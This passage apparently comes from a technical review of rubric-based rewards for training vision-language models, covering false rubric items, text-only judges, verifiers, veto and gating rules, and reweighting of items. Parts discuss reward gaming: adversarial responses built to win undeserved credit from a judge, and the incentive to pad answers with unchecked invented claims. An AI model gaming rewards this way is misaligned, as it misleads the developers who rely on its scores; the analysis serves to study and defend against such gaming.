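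The text-only model can correct arithmetic, but it cannot check the solutions' descriptions of the image. Suppose six rollouts on the chart question reach 25%, and all six misread the bars as 60 and 75. The calculation 15 ÷ 60 is correct and appears in every successful solution, so "2023 revenue is 60" could become a rubric item. If three of the six had read 40 and three 60, the model could not determine which reading was right, because both are consistent with the correct answer. Agreement among solutions is better evidence for a reasoning step than for a reading of the image, since the same model may misread the same image the same way each time.

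### How items go wrong

Tian and colleagues describe their method as decomposing the reference answer into items, which is accurate when the reference includes a worked solution. When the reference is only "25%", there is almost nothing to decompose, so the annotating model has to read the bars itself, work out how to reach the answer and write items about both. Many of the visual items may therefore depend on one model's reading of the image.

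If that reading is wrong, the items are false. Suppose the annotating model misreads the scale as rollout B did and writes items for 60 and 75. These values also give 25%, so comparing them with the reference answer would not catch the mistake. Rollout A, which read the chart correctly, fails both reading items and the pitfall item, while rollout B satisfies every item. This is worse than an outcome reward, which gives both rollouts the same score, because the rubric favours the rollout that misread the chart.

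The annotating model might notice a different misreading. If it read the bars as 40 and 60, it would calculate growth of 50%, and the conflict with the reference answer could prompt it to check the chart again. The reference answer thus helps exclude misreadings that make the answer wrong, which an outcome reward already penalises. It does not help with misreadings that leave the answer unchanged, which are the ones developers need a rubric to catch. Tian and colleagues recognise that errors in turning visual evidence into text can pass directly into the reward, because their judge never receives the image.

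A false item does harm when some rollouts share the annotating model's misreading and gain an advantage from it. If no rollout makes the same mistake, they all fail the item, so it doesn't separate them. Shared misreadings are most likely with images that are hard for both models to read, such as those with crowded charts or small print.

Even a low error rate could affect many examples. If, hypothetically, 3% of the visual items in V-Rubrics were false, that would be about 6,300 items. With four visual items per example and independent errors, about 11% of examples would contain at least one false item.

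Using several annotating models, as in RLR3, should reduce the problem. If each of three models had a 10% chance of misreading a bar, and their errors were independent, two or more would misread it in only 2.8% of cases. But the models probably misread many of the same images, so the improvement would be smaller.

Splitting a solution too finely can also penalise the same mistake twice. Suppose the chart rubric also included "States that revenue rose by 10", with a weight of 3. A response that misread only the 2024 bar would fail both this item and the 2024 reading, losing 6 of 13 positive points (46%) instead of 3 of 10 (30%). Rewording the extra item as "Subtracts the 2023 value from the 2024 value" would still check the subtraction without penalising the misreading again. The division item in the chart rubric works the same way, so rollout B can pass it.

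Rubrics can also reject valid solutions. A response might calculate 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 and conclude that revenue grew by 25%. This is correct, but it never divides the increase, so a strict judge would fail it on the division item. An item such as "Uses the 2023 value as the base for the growth rate" would accept both methods. The instruction to treat the reference as guidance only should discourage items that copy the reference's exact method, but the annotating model may still write items around the first method it finds.

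AutoRubric partly protects against this, because a step that only some successful solutions contain should not become a rubric item. This works only if the model already uses more than one method. If all its successful solutions calculate the increase first, the rubric may require that step, and training would then discourage correct solutions that skip it.

### Human checks

Of the three methods, only AutoRubric comes with a human assessment of its items. Two graduate students rated 100 randomly chosen rubrics from 1 to 5 for relevance to the problem and correctness in evaluating solutions. The average was 4.18, which suggests that most of the rubrics were at least usable.

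The two students' ratings differed by 0.82 points on average, which Jia and colleagues describe as strong agreement. The agreement looks weaker when most ratings are near the top of the scale. If two people rated at random, giving 45% fives, 35% fours, 15% threes and 5% twos, their ratings would average 4.20 and differ by 0.91 points on average, only slightly more than the students' did. Because relevance and correctness share a single score, the ratings also don't show how many individual items were false.

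Tian and colleagues report no human audit of V-Rubrics and leave evaluation on larger human-checked sets to future work. Yu and colleagues tested their judge against labels from several leading models, but those labels record only how well a response meets the rubric items, not whether the items themselves are good.

Chen and colleagues describe some ways to improve model-written rubrics. Shi and colleagues (2025) had experts revise a model's draft rubrics once, before language models used them for evaluation at scale. Shen and colleagues split overly broad items and removed misdirected or redundant ones. Automatic editing like this could help with double-counting and vague wording. But someone has to compare the item with the image to find a misread bar.

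Without an audit, the error rate among the 209,436 visual items in V-Rubrics is unknown, but the audit need not be large. If about 5% of the items were false, checking a random sample of 400 against their images would estimate the rate to within roughly two percentage points.

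## Checking each item against a response

A true rubric item still produces a wrong reward if the judge misapplies it. The judge must check each rollout against every item in its rubric, which in V-Rubrics means thousands of verdicts per training step. The setup of this check therefore affects both the cost of training and the reliability of the reward.

### Judges that do not see the image

The judge in V-Rubrics returns 1 if a response satisfies an item and 0 if not. It never receives the image, and does not need it during training because Gemini-3-Pro used the image to write the items.

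AutoRubric works the same way. Jia and colleagues argue that comparing a response with explicit items requires only language ability, and that leaving out the image makes judging simpler and cheaper. Their judge, gpt-oss-20b, is a text-only model with about 20 billion parameters. Tian and colleagues use Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, a vision-language model more than ten times as large, which can process images but isn't given the image here.

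Fixing the number in the item also makes grading more consistent. A judge that looked at the chart might read the 2023 bar as 40 for one rollout and 45 for another. With a fixed number, the judge compares all twelve rollouts with the same value, although that value may be wrong.

The drawback is that some correct statements make sense only with the image. Suppose a response correctly says that the left-hand bar is at 40 and the right-hand bar is at 50, but doesn't say that the left-hand bar is for 2023. A strict judge would fail both reading items. A lenient judge would pass them, but it would also pass the same sentence about a chart with the years in the opposite order. Training with a strict judge would favour responses that name the years, which is probably harmless.

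### False claims that no item names

A more serious problem is that a response may add false claims that no rubric item checks. Suppose a fifth rollout, E, reads the bars as 40 and 50, divides 10 by 40, and answers 25%. It also adds that revenue had dipped to 30 in 2022, although the chart has no bar for that year. The pitfall item covers only wrong values for the two real bars, so E satisfies all five items in the chart rubric and earns the same reward as rollout A.

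A judge without the image can't detect the invention, because the year 2022 appears only in the response. Showing it the image would not change its verdicts on the five items. To penalise E, developers would need both an item such as "Makes no claim that the chart contradicts" and a judge that can see the chart.

The score therefore depends more on how many of the listed facts a response contains than on whether it invents others. FaithScore, the earlier evaluation tool, instead checks the claims in the response against the image. A response with the two listed bar values and five invented details would satisfy both reading items, but the image would support only two of its seven claims. Tian and colleagues call their largest class of items "visual faithfulness", but most of these items can only test whether a response includes particular true statements.

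Pitfall items reduce the problem when the annotating model can predict the mistake. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the items before the training rollouts existed, so it had to anticipate mistakes without seeing them. A misread bar is much easier to predict than a made-up bar for 2022 that isn't in the chart.

This also gives the model an incentive to say more. An extra sentence might satisfy another item, while a false one doesn't lower the score unless it violates a pitfall item or contradicts something the rubric checks. Jia and colleagues found that AutoRubric consistently produced longer responses than answer-only training. They attribute this to more extended and coherent reasoning, which is plausible, but length doesn't show whether the additional statements were true.

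### Extracting a value or judging a statement

In Yu and colleagues' RLR3, the models that draft the rubric attach a deterministic verifier to every item that code can check. In the judge's training data, 61% of items have a verifier, and 85% of examples contain at least one such item.

To check an item, a language model acting as an extractor first reads the question, the response, the item and the verifier's name, and returns the value that the response gives. The verifier then compares this value with the target. For the item "States the revenue for 2023", the extractor should return 60 from rollout B, and the verifier should compare it with 40 and give 0. If the response contains no such value, the extractor returns an empty string, which also earns 0.

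RLR3 has six verifiers:

| Verifier | What it compares | Stored target | Extracted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words or formulas copied from an image | Export Volume | Export Volume |
| Expression | Numbers, formulas or option letters | 4/6 | 2/3 |
| Time | Dates and times | 18:15 | 18:15 |
| List | Several pieces of text | M-30, M-31, M-31UK | M-30, M-31 |
| Box | Rectangles around objects | 531, 118, 892, 435 | 529, 119, 890, 433 |
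| Point | Positions in an image | 591, 234 | 589, 236 |

The expression and time verifiers give 1 for equivalent values and 0 otherwise, so 2/3 matches 4/6. The text, box and point verifiers can give fractions. For two boxes, the program divides the area they share by the total area they cover, which gives about 0.98 for the pair in the table. With several boxes, it finds the best pairing between target and response, adds up the pairs' scores, and divides by the number of boxes in whichever has more. If a response gives both of two target boxes exactly but adds a third around an object that isn't there, it scores 2/3. The box verifier therefore penalises invented objects without a separate rubric item.

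Yu and colleagues require each verifier to check a value extracted from the response, never the extractor's own judgement. Without this rule, a drafting model could turn almost any item into a yes-or-no question for the extractor and have a program check that the answer was "yes". The extractor would then make the real decision, and the program would add nothing. They also give the drafting models only the verifiers that suit the task, such as the text verifier for reading printed words.

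Items that fail this test go to a judge, which gives 0, 0.5 or 1. A score of 0.5 means the answer is partly correct, is incomplete or contains a minor error. "Divides the increase by the 2023 value" would probably go to the judge, since responses can express the step in many ways. A single model extracts values for some items and scores the others, returning all the results for a response in one output with a sentence or two of explanation for each item.

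### Hiding the target and the image

An extractor that could see the target might copy it instead of finding the value in the response, as the previous section explained. An extractor that could see the image might similarly read the value from the image, which Yu and colleagues call self-answering. For example, if a response gives only "25%" and never mentions the bars, the extractor could read the 2023 bar itself and return 40. The verifier would then give full credit for a reading that wasn't in the response.

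They therefore hide the target from the extractor and the image from both the extractor and the judge. The judge receives a written reference because it must compare two phrases to decide whether they mean the same thing. Judged items still carry some risk of anchoring on that reference.

Yu and colleagues tested these choices on 1,000 regular responses and 1,000 faulty ones. The faulty set had 250 responses of each of four kinds: those that discussed the problem without giving a final answer, irrelevant ones, wrong but plausible ones, and adversarial ones designed to win undeserved credit. A language model wrote the first three kinds and labelled which items each response satisfied. For all four kinds, two other models then checked the labels, and a program removed responses that accidentally contained the target.

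The table gives accuracy on regular responses and the false positive rate on each kind of faulty response. A false positive is credit for an item that the response does not satisfy.

| Setting | Regular (accuracy) | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image shown | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
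| Targets exposed | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No verifiers | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on regular responses hardly changed, but all three alternatives had a higher false positive rate than the default in every category. (Yu and colleagues give the accuracy range as 94.9% to 95.3% in their text, but their table lists 94.6% with targets exposed.)

The likely reason is that most ordinary responses state a value. If a response says 40 and the target is 40, an extractor that copies the target returns the same result as one that reads the response. The two differ only when the response omits the value or gets it wrong. Developers who tested a judge only on ordinary responses could therefore conclude that giving it the image and the targets does no harm. This matters more in training, where a rare kind of undeserved credit can become common.

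False positive rates on responses with no final answer support this explanation. Exposing the targets raised the rate from 10.5% to 15.9% for extracted values, but only from 13.9% to 15.4% for judged items, where the judge could see a reference either way. Yu and colleagues call this setting "unlimited exposure", so the model may also have received the image. If so, the targets would account for only part of the increase.

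In one of their examples, a verifier catches a missing answer that a judge overlooks. The question asks which component of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam, and the answer is "boiler". The response describes the process at length but never names the component, so the extractor returns an empty string and the verifier gives 0. A judge comparing the same response with the reference gives full credit because the description matches what a boiler does.

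The differences are small in absolute terms. Each category has 250 responses with about three items each, or roughly 790 verdicts, so the increase from 11.5% to 14.1% when the judge sees the image is at most about 20 verdicts. Their consistent direction makes chance a less likely explanation, but the comparisons are not independent, because Yu and colleagues tested every setting on the same responses.

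The audit also can't show the possible benefits of letting the judge see the image, because it measures whether verdicts agree with the rubric. If an item listed the bar's value as 60 when it was 40, a judge that noticed the mistake and rejected the item would score lower. A judge would also gain nothing by noticing an invented claim that no item covered. The results support hiding the image from a judge that applies a fixed list of items, but they do not show that a text-only check is the best way to measure visual faithfulness.

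### Training the judge

The 95.0% in the default row comes from a judge that Yu and colleagues trained for the task. They sampled responses to their training questions, had several leading models score each response against its rubric, and kept the median score for each item. They then trained a smaller model by reinforcement learning, with one reward for correctly formatted output and another for matching the retained values and scores.

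| Judge | Correct verdicts per item | Responses with every verdict correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.7% | 51.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 94.3% | 85.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95.0% | 87.3% |

Before training, the model chose the right route and verifier for 82.0% of items. Both kinds of training raised this to 100%. Supervised fine-tuning alone produced almost all of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added less than one percentage point per item. The final judge was right on 96.3% of extracted values and 93.1% of judged items, so extraction seems easier than judging.

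These figures measure agreement with other models, since the correct labels came from a vote among them. If the voting models shared a mistake and the judge made the same one, the test would count the verdict as correct. Yu and colleagues also balanced the test set between responses that lost credit on some item and responses that did not, so accuracy during training could be higher or lower. Tian and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the judge in V-Rubrics.

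### How many calls and how many errors

V-Rubrics checks each item in a separate call. With an average of seven items and twelve rollouts, each prompt needs 84 calls. Another twelve compare the final answers with the reference, for a total of about 96. A batch of 192 prompts needs roughly 18,000 calls, and one pass through the dataset needs about 4.8 million. Answer-only training would need only the twelve answer checks per prompt, so the rubric multiplies the number of calls by eight.

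In the simpler version of their method, Tian and colleagues limit the compute each call uses by capping the judge's output at eight tokens, which is enough for a verdict but not an explanation. In the version that assigns credit within a response, the judge also returns the sentence that supports its verdict, and the cap is 8,192 tokens.

AutoRubric needs far fewer calls because the judge checks all the items for a response in one call, so eight rollouts take eight calls per prompt. Even so, Jia and colleagues found that the judge made each training step about 40% longer. Running several copies of the judge in parallel would reduce the delay but require more GPUs. Combining the items could also affect accuracy, because a judge that has just passed three items may be more likely to pass the fourth, whereas verdicts made in separate calls can't influence each other.

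Calls can also fail. Tian and colleagues retry a failed call up to three times. If the verdict is still missing, the simpler version scores it as 0, so a rollout can lose reward because of a technical fault. The version that assigns credit within a response leaves the missing verdict out instead. Neither version counts a failed call on a pitfall item as a violation.

Errors accumulate with the number of items. As an illustration, and not a measurement of V-Rubrics, suppose that each verdict is right 95% of the time and that errors are independent. The chance that all seven verdicts for a rollout are right is

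$$0.95^7 \approx 0.70$$

Almost one rollout in three would therefore have at least one wrong verdict. Across twelve rollouts, the judge would make about four mistakes in 84 verdicts and would have about a 1% chance of making none.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. RLR3's test set averages 3.15 items per response, so independent errors at 95% accuracy would leave about 85% of responses with no errors. The measured figure was 87.3%, which suggests that errors cluster slightly in the same responses. If they clustered similarly in V-Rubrics, somewhat more than 70% of rollouts would have no errors.

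How much damage these errors do depends on whether they follow a pattern. If they are random, a rollout that satisfies an item passes 95% of the time and one that does not passes 5%. Their scores on the item then differ by 0.90 on average instead of 1, so training still receives most of the signal. *Rate or Fate?* uses the same difference between acceptance rates to analyse imperfect checks on final answers.

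Random errors do more harm when the rollouts are equally good. Suppose all twelve satisfy every item and give the right answer. Their scores should tie and produce no update. If the judge wrongly fails one item in one rollout, that rollout's score falls below the rest. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the rollout receives an advantage of about −3.3 and each of the others about +0.3, even if the item has little weight. Over many groups these updates should mostly cancel, but they add noise to training.

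Systematic errors by the judge do not cancel out. If a judge tends to fail correct statements written in an unusual style, training will discourage that style. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may favour certain writing styles or forms of reasoning, and that using a Qwen model to judge another Qwen model may introduce bias. Wrongly passing an item for every rollout does less harm, because it raises all the scores equally and leaves the comparison between rollouts unchanged.

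### Comparing steps with a reference chain

*Genesis* uses a judge to score the reasoning as a whole instead of checking separate facts. The judge gives each response three scores between 0 and 1:

- logical validity: whether each step follows from earlier steps and the visual evidence
- completeness: whether each step matches the corresponding step in a reference chain of reasoning
- process consistency: whether the steps form a coherent chain without contradictions or circular arguments

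These three criteria are the same for every question. The question-specific details come from the reference chain, which has four steps: describe the overall image, identify the important elements, reason through the problem, and give the answer. For the chart question, the second step would contain the bar values of 40 and 50. A response that read them as 60 and 75 should lose marks for completeness, but the judge has to decide how many.

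The reference chains in *Genesis* have an advantage over rubrics that depend on a model's reading of an existing image, because the data pipeline has a record of the change it requested to each image. A program starts with a real image and has an image generator make a specific change, such as adding or removing an object, that alters the correct answer. It then produces variants that keep this answer but differ in lighting, viewpoint or background. Because the generator may not carry out the instruction correctly, two vision-language models read the edited image to determine the new answer.

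Graded scores leave more to the judge's discretion than true-or-false items do. Two judges might agree that a response contains a mistake but give it 0.4 and 0.7 for validity. *Genesis* lists noise from the judge among its limitations.

Matching steps to a reference can also penalise valid alternatives, just as an over-specific rubric item can. In *Genesis*, the 32-billion-parameter model did best with reinforcement learning alone, and supervised fine-tuning beforehand reduced its performance on maths-heavy benchmarks. *Genesis* attributes this to fine-tuning making the model imitate the annotated chains too rigidly. A high weight on completeness could have a similar effect, because it also rewards closeness to those chains.

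The rubric's measured gains over answer-only training were modest. At 32 billion parameters, with the same data and optimiser, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 68.5% on LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning about images, and from 45.2% to 46.5% on EMMA, another visual reasoning benchmark. The gains on MathVista, MMMU and MMMU-Pro were between 0.05 and 0.22 points. With a single score for each benchmark, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The comparison also tests all three criteria together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of matching the reference chain.

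### When the judge must see the output

A text-only judge works for V-Rubrics because the response is text and each item already states the relevant fact about the image. If the model's output is visual, no one has put the relevant facts about it into words, so the judge has to look at it.

*PrismaCoder*, whose models write code for charts, web pages and other graphics, uses two sets of rubric items. The judge checks code items against the program and visual items against the image it produces. The judge gives each item a score between 0 and 1, and the overall score combines the averages for the two sets. A program that fails to run or produce an image scores 0 without being judged.

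One web page shows why both sets are necessary. Its code contained all the required text, colours and layout elements, and it passed all five code checks. But on the rendered page, the footer covered part of another section and cut off a button. The page passed only one of five visual checks and scored 0.18. A judge that gave only an overall mark rated it 78 out of 100, higher than about four fifths of the pages in the pool.

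RubricRL, which trains models to generate images from text, also needs a judge that can process images, because its rubric items describe the generated picture. In both cases the judge examines the model's output, whereas in the image setting of RLR3's audit, the judge could use the input image to fill in an answer missing from the response.

A judge that sees the output can still make errors, and these can affect more than the reward. *PrismaCoder* also uses rubric scores to choose its reinforcement learning questions. For each of three output formats, the fine-tuned model answers 20,000 medium or hard questions five times each, and the pipeline keeps the 5,000 whose scores vary most. This is meant to select questions on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. But an inconsistent judge also makes scores vary, so the pipeline may keep some questions whose answers are all of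 similar quality. *PrismaCoder* uses different models to write the rubric items and to check answers against them, so that the judge does not repeat the rubric writer's biases. This may reduce systematic errors, but it does not prevent random ones.

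## Combining item scores into a reward with partial credit

Checking a rollout against the rubric gives one verdict per item, but standard GRPO compares rollouts by a single number. The formula that combines the verdicts determines how much a correct reading of the image counts relative to a correct answer, and whether one mistake can cancel all other credit. Some methods standardise each item separately before combining them, as the next section explains.

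### Summing items or asking for one score

*Rubrics as Rewards*, which trains text-only models on medical and scientific questions, uses a normalised weighted sum:

$$r = \frac{w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \cdots + w_k c_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response satisfies that item and 0 if not. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns. Dividing by the total keeps rewards between 0 and 1 however many items a rubric has. If the only item is "the final answer matches the stored answer", the formula gives 1 or 0, so RLVR is the special case of a rubric with one item.

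The paper compares this sum with a simpler procedure, in which the judge reads the response and the whole rubric, then gives a single rating from 1 to 10. Training with either procedure improved the model, and the single rating gave the best results overall. Its relative gain over a judge that rated responses without a rubric or reference answer was up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

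The paper's explanation is that fixed weights can be brittle and hard to tune. The researchers chose the weights for the sum by hand: 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. A judge that gives one overall rating can penalize a mistake more heavily when it ruins the response, whereas a sum always subtracts the same amount. But developers can't see from a single rating which items lowered the score, and they have no separate verdicts to assign to parts of the response. The comparison used only one 7-billion-parameter text model and one set of weights, so it is weak evidence against sums in general. The vision-language methods below all use sums.

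### Blending the rubric with the answer

In the simpler version of V-Rubrics, Tian and colleagues give half of the reward for the final answer and half for the rubric:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{ans}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{rub}}$$

$R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{rub}}$ is the normalised sum over the items with positive weights. (A separate reward for correct formatting is left out here.)

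The chart question about revenue growth shows the effect. The two bar readings and the division each have a weight of 3, and giving the answer as a whole per cent has a weight of 1. As before, A makes no mistakes, B misreads both bars but reaches 25%, C's only mistake is dividing by the wrong year's revenue, and D makes three mistakes. The last two columns add the pitfall item, discussed below.

| Rollout | Answer | Rubric score | Reward | Advantage | Reward with veto | Advantage with veto |
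|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | +1.38 | 1.00 | +1.62 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | +0.46 | 0.00 | −0.83 |
| C | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 | −0.61 | 0.35 | +0.03 |
| D | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | −1.23 | 0.00 | −0.83 |

Answer-only GRPO gave rollouts A and B an advantage of +1 and C and D an advantage of −1, so the group as a whole did not favour the correct readings. With the blended reward and no veto, the two rollouts that read both bars correctly have advantages of +1.38 and −0.61. These total +0.77, while the two rollouts with a misreading total −0.77, so the update now favours the correct readings of 40 and 50.

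However, B's advantage is still positive, so the update also makes its false readings more probable. With half of the reward on the answer, a response with a correct answer earns at least 0.5 however badly the model read the chart, and one with a wrong answer earns at most 0.5. B's advantage would become negative in this group only if the answer's share of the reward fell below about 29%. Below about 23%, C would outrank B even though C's answer is wrong.

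Tian and colleagues report results only for an equal split. In *RuCL*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the answer's share of the reward between 0.5 and 0.9 while training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a short list of general rubric items. They got the best results at 0.7. Lowering the share to 0.5 reduced accuracy on a counting benchmark from 85.5% to 79.0%, and raising it to 0.9 reduced accuracy on WeMath from 71.5% to 53.8%. The WeMath drop is odd because it leaves the model below its untrained accuracy of 58.5%, even though a share of 0.9 is close to answer-only training, which improved average accuracy. Some of the variation is therefore probably noise between runs, and the best share for one rubric may not suit another.

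### What a veto adds and removes

Tian and colleagues treat pitfall items as vetoes. If the judge confirms that a response makes the mistake named in the item, the response loses its credit for the answer and for every other item. The pitfall weights of −1 and −2 therefore do not affect the size of the penalty.

On the chart question, B and D violate the pitfall item against giving any other value for a bar, so the veto sets their rewards to 0. B's advantage falls from +0.46 to −0.83, so training now discourages its false readings. C's advantage rises to about zero, so its correct readings are no longer penalised. Correct readings now receive a total advantage of +1.65 across the group, more than twice the total without the veto.

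The drawback is that B and D both score 0, even though B calculated correctly from the values it misread for both bars, while D made two more mistakes after its misreading. If all four rollouts misread a bar, they would all score 0 and the group would produce no update.

A veto also increases the damage from a false item. If the chart rubric wrongly listed the bars as 60 and 75, response A would still earn 0.70 without a veto and have an advantage of +0.62. With the veto, it would score 0 and have an advantage of −0.58, so training would discourage the only fully correct response.

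The judge's mistakes also matter more for the same reason. If a rubric has two pitfall items and the judge wrongly reports a violation of each 5% of the time, independently, a flawless response loses its entire reward in about one case in ten.

A milder option is to treat the pitfall as an ordinary item, as *Rubrics as Rewards* does, so that avoiding the mistake earns credit. If the chart's pitfall item had a weight of 2, the four rewards would be 1.00, 0.67, 0.38 and 0.13. All four rollouts would still get different rewards, but B would keep a positive advantage. A response that says nothing about the chart would also earn credit for avoiding the pitfall. A veto is therefore more useful when the mistake is serious and the item is very likely to be true. Tian and colleagues report no comparison with and without the veto, so its effect on their results is unknown.

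### Rescaling scores and gating on essential items

Some of the deterministic verifiers that Yu and colleagues use in RLR3 return fractional scores instead of 0 or 1. When a model copies a long passage from an image, a response with one mistake and a response with ten may both score above 0.9. In a weighted sum, the difference between those two scores is very small compared with the difference between passing and failing an item scored 0 or 1.

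RLR3 therefore stretches the scores on each item within a group before adding them:

$$\tilde{s}_i = \ell + (u - \ell)\,\frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the raw score of rollout $i$ on the item, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the group. The lower limit $\ell$ is 0 if the lowest score is below a threshold and 0.5 otherwise. The upper limit $u$ is 1 if the highest score is above the threshold and 0.5 otherwise. If all the scores are equal, every rollout gets $u$ if they are above the threshold and $\ell$ otherwise.

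With an illustrative threshold of 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Raw scores in the group | Rescaled scores |
|---|---|
| 0.92, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.50, 0.75, 1.00 |
| 0.40, 0.45, 0.48 | 0.00, 0.31, 0.50 |
| 0.40, 0.70, 0.95 | 0.00, 0.55, 1.00 |

The limits prevent the best of several failures from receiving full credit, as the second row shows. The rescaling is meant to give a finely scored item more influence relative to the others. At this threshold, it leaves scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged, so it affects only items with finer scores. It would also have no effect in a rubric with a single item and no further rules, because GRPO's standardisation already removes differences of scale.

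RLR3 then applies a gate, which sets the whole reward to 0 in either of two cases:

- The response has a rescaled score below 0.5 on any essential item.
- It has rescaled scores of at least 0.5 but below 1 on two or more essential items.

Otherwise the reward is the weighted sum of all the rescaled scores. Separate rules give 0 to responses that repeat themselves endlessly, mix languages or exceed the length limit.

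The gate stops a response from making up for a missing answer with extra facts, but it uses the rescaled scores, which depend on the other rollouts. Suppose a rubric has two essential items and three rollouts score 0.92, 0.95 and 0.98 on both. After rescaling, the weakest rollout has 0.5 on both items and the middle one has 0.75 on both. Each has two partial scores and receives 0, so only the best rollout earns any reward. If all three had scored 0.92 on both items, every score would become 1 and all three would earn full reward.

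GRPO compares rollouts within the group, so it would discourage the weakest of the three even without the gate. The gate also discourages the middle one, whose advantage would otherwise be zero, and gives it the same reward as a response that never answered the question.

On the chart question, the gate gives partial credit only if the answer is correct. If the growth of 25% is essential and the bar readings are additional, C and D both receive 0, even though C read the bars correctly. The readings only separate A from B. Yu and colleagues compared their complete method with answer-only training, so their results don't show how much the rescaling or the gate contributed.

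### Items that cannot separate the rollouts

A saturated item is one that every rollout in a group passes, and a dead item is one that every rollout fails. Either kind adds the same amount to every reward in the group, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's mean reward. For example, "States that revenue in 2023 was 40" may be the most important item in the rubric, but if all twelve rollouts pass it, it provides no training signal.

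Tyagi and colleagues measured how common such items are. They built a dataset of 10,000 tasks with images and 84,403 human-written rubric items, weighted from 1 to 5. They sampled groups of responses from two untrained models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma 3 12B, to 1,300 prompts from this dataset and the English part of HealthBench. A judge checked each response against every item in its rubric.

Depending on the model and dataset, 17% to 26% of the items were saturated and 20% to 33% were dead. Together, these items carried 45% to 51% of the weight within their categories, such as visual perception or instruction following. The weights humans assigned were almost uncorrelated with how much an item separated the rollouts, and about half of the items with the highest weights did not separate them at all.

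In a plain weighted sum, GRPO already compensates for items that do not vary. Subtracting the mean removes their contribution, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the remaining differences. Deleting a saturated item from such a rubric would leave every advantage unchanged, so these items do not halve the training signal.

Saturated and dead items do matter when the rubric is only part of the reward, because they reduce the rubric's influence relative to the other parts. In the V-Rubrics blend, the rubric can normally change the reward by up to 0.5. If items with half of the rubric's weight are saturated or dead, the rest can change the reward by at most 0.25, while the answer still counts for 0.5. Categories with saturated or dead items can likewise lose influence relative to other categories when each has a fixed share of the reward, as in Tyagi and colleagues' method.

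### Moving weight to items that vary

Their method, POW3R, adjusts the weights during training. It starts from a category-balanced reward, which calculates a normalised weighted sum for each category and averages the results. Each item also has a factor that multiplies its human weight. All factors start at 1, and after each pass through the training data, POW3R updates them as follows:

1. For each item, it takes the share $p$ of a prompt's rollouts that passed and calculates the standard deviation of the verdicts, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, with a tiny constant added under the root. This is largest when half of the rollouts pass, and close to 0 for saturated and dead items.
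2. It divides the result by the weighted average for the item's category, so an item that varies more than its neighbours gets a value above 1.
3. It averages this value with 1 and keeps the result between 0.67 and 1.5.
4. It moves the item's factor one fifth of the way from its old value to the new one.

The program then multiplies each weight by its factor and rescales the weights so that each category keeps its share of the reward.

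Suppose a category consists of the two bar readings, each with a weight of 3. All 16 rollouts pass the 2023 reading and 8 pass the 2024 reading. Step 3 gives 0.67 for the 2023 reading and about 1.48 for the 2024 reading. After one update, their factors are about 0.93 and 1.10, so the 2024 reading's share of the category rises from 50% to 54%. If these pass rates continued over many updates, its share would approach 69%.

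The lower limit keeps some weight on items whose scores don't currently vary, because a dead item can become useful once the model sometimes satisfies it, and the model could get worse on a saturated one. When Tyagi and colleagues applied the rule to the groups from their survey, the share of weight on saturated and dead items fell by 8 percentage points on the image tasks and 12 on HealthBench.

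### Testing partial credit directly

Tyagi and colleagues trained six models with GRPO, using four ways of combining the same item verdicts into a reward. The all-or-nothing reward gives 1 only if a response satisfies every required item (or, on HealthBench, earns a perfect score). The static reward is a weighted sum of the verdicts. The other two are the category-balanced reward and POW3R. Because the items and the judge stay the same, comparing the all-or-nothing reward with the static one isolates the effect of partial credit.

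The table shows the average rubric score on test prompts, in per cent, with strict completion in brackets. Strict completion is the percentage of prompts on which the response satisfies every required item. The first three rows are image tasks and the last three are HealthBench.

| Model | Untrained | All-or-nothing | Static | Category-balanced | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 42.6 (14.7) | 42.8 (14.6) | 47.1 (17.9) | 47.9 (18.7) | 48.8 (20.2) |
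| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.8 (18.4) | 47.0 (18.3) | 49.5 (20.7) | 50.4 (21.6) | 51.6 (22.6) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.1 (7.7) | 33.9 (7.6) | 35.8 (8.5) | 36.7 (9.4) | 37.8 (10.3) |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0 (4.2) | 27.8 (4.0) | 29.6 (3.8) | 30.5 (4.6) | 32.7 (5.4) |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.8 (4.4) | 27.9 (4.4) | 29.9 (4.5) | 30.7 (4.8) | 31.5 (4.6) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.3 (2.4) | 24.2 (2.2) | 25.4 (2.8) | 27.1 (2.6) | 28.1 (2.7) |

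Training with the all-or-nothing reward left the models' average scores within 0.2 points of the untrained models' scores. It did not improve strict completion either, even though that is the result it directly rewards. The static sum, which gives partial credit, raised strict completion on all three image models, so partial credit was the better way to get complete responses.

One likely reason is that complete responses are rare, so most groups contain none and produce no update. Judge errors make this worse. The judges agreed with a more careful reference judge on 91% to 94% of verdicts. If a judge were right 93% of the time on each of eight required items, and its errors were independent, it would recognise a perfect response only 56% of the time. With a weighted sum, each of these errors would remove only a little of the reward.

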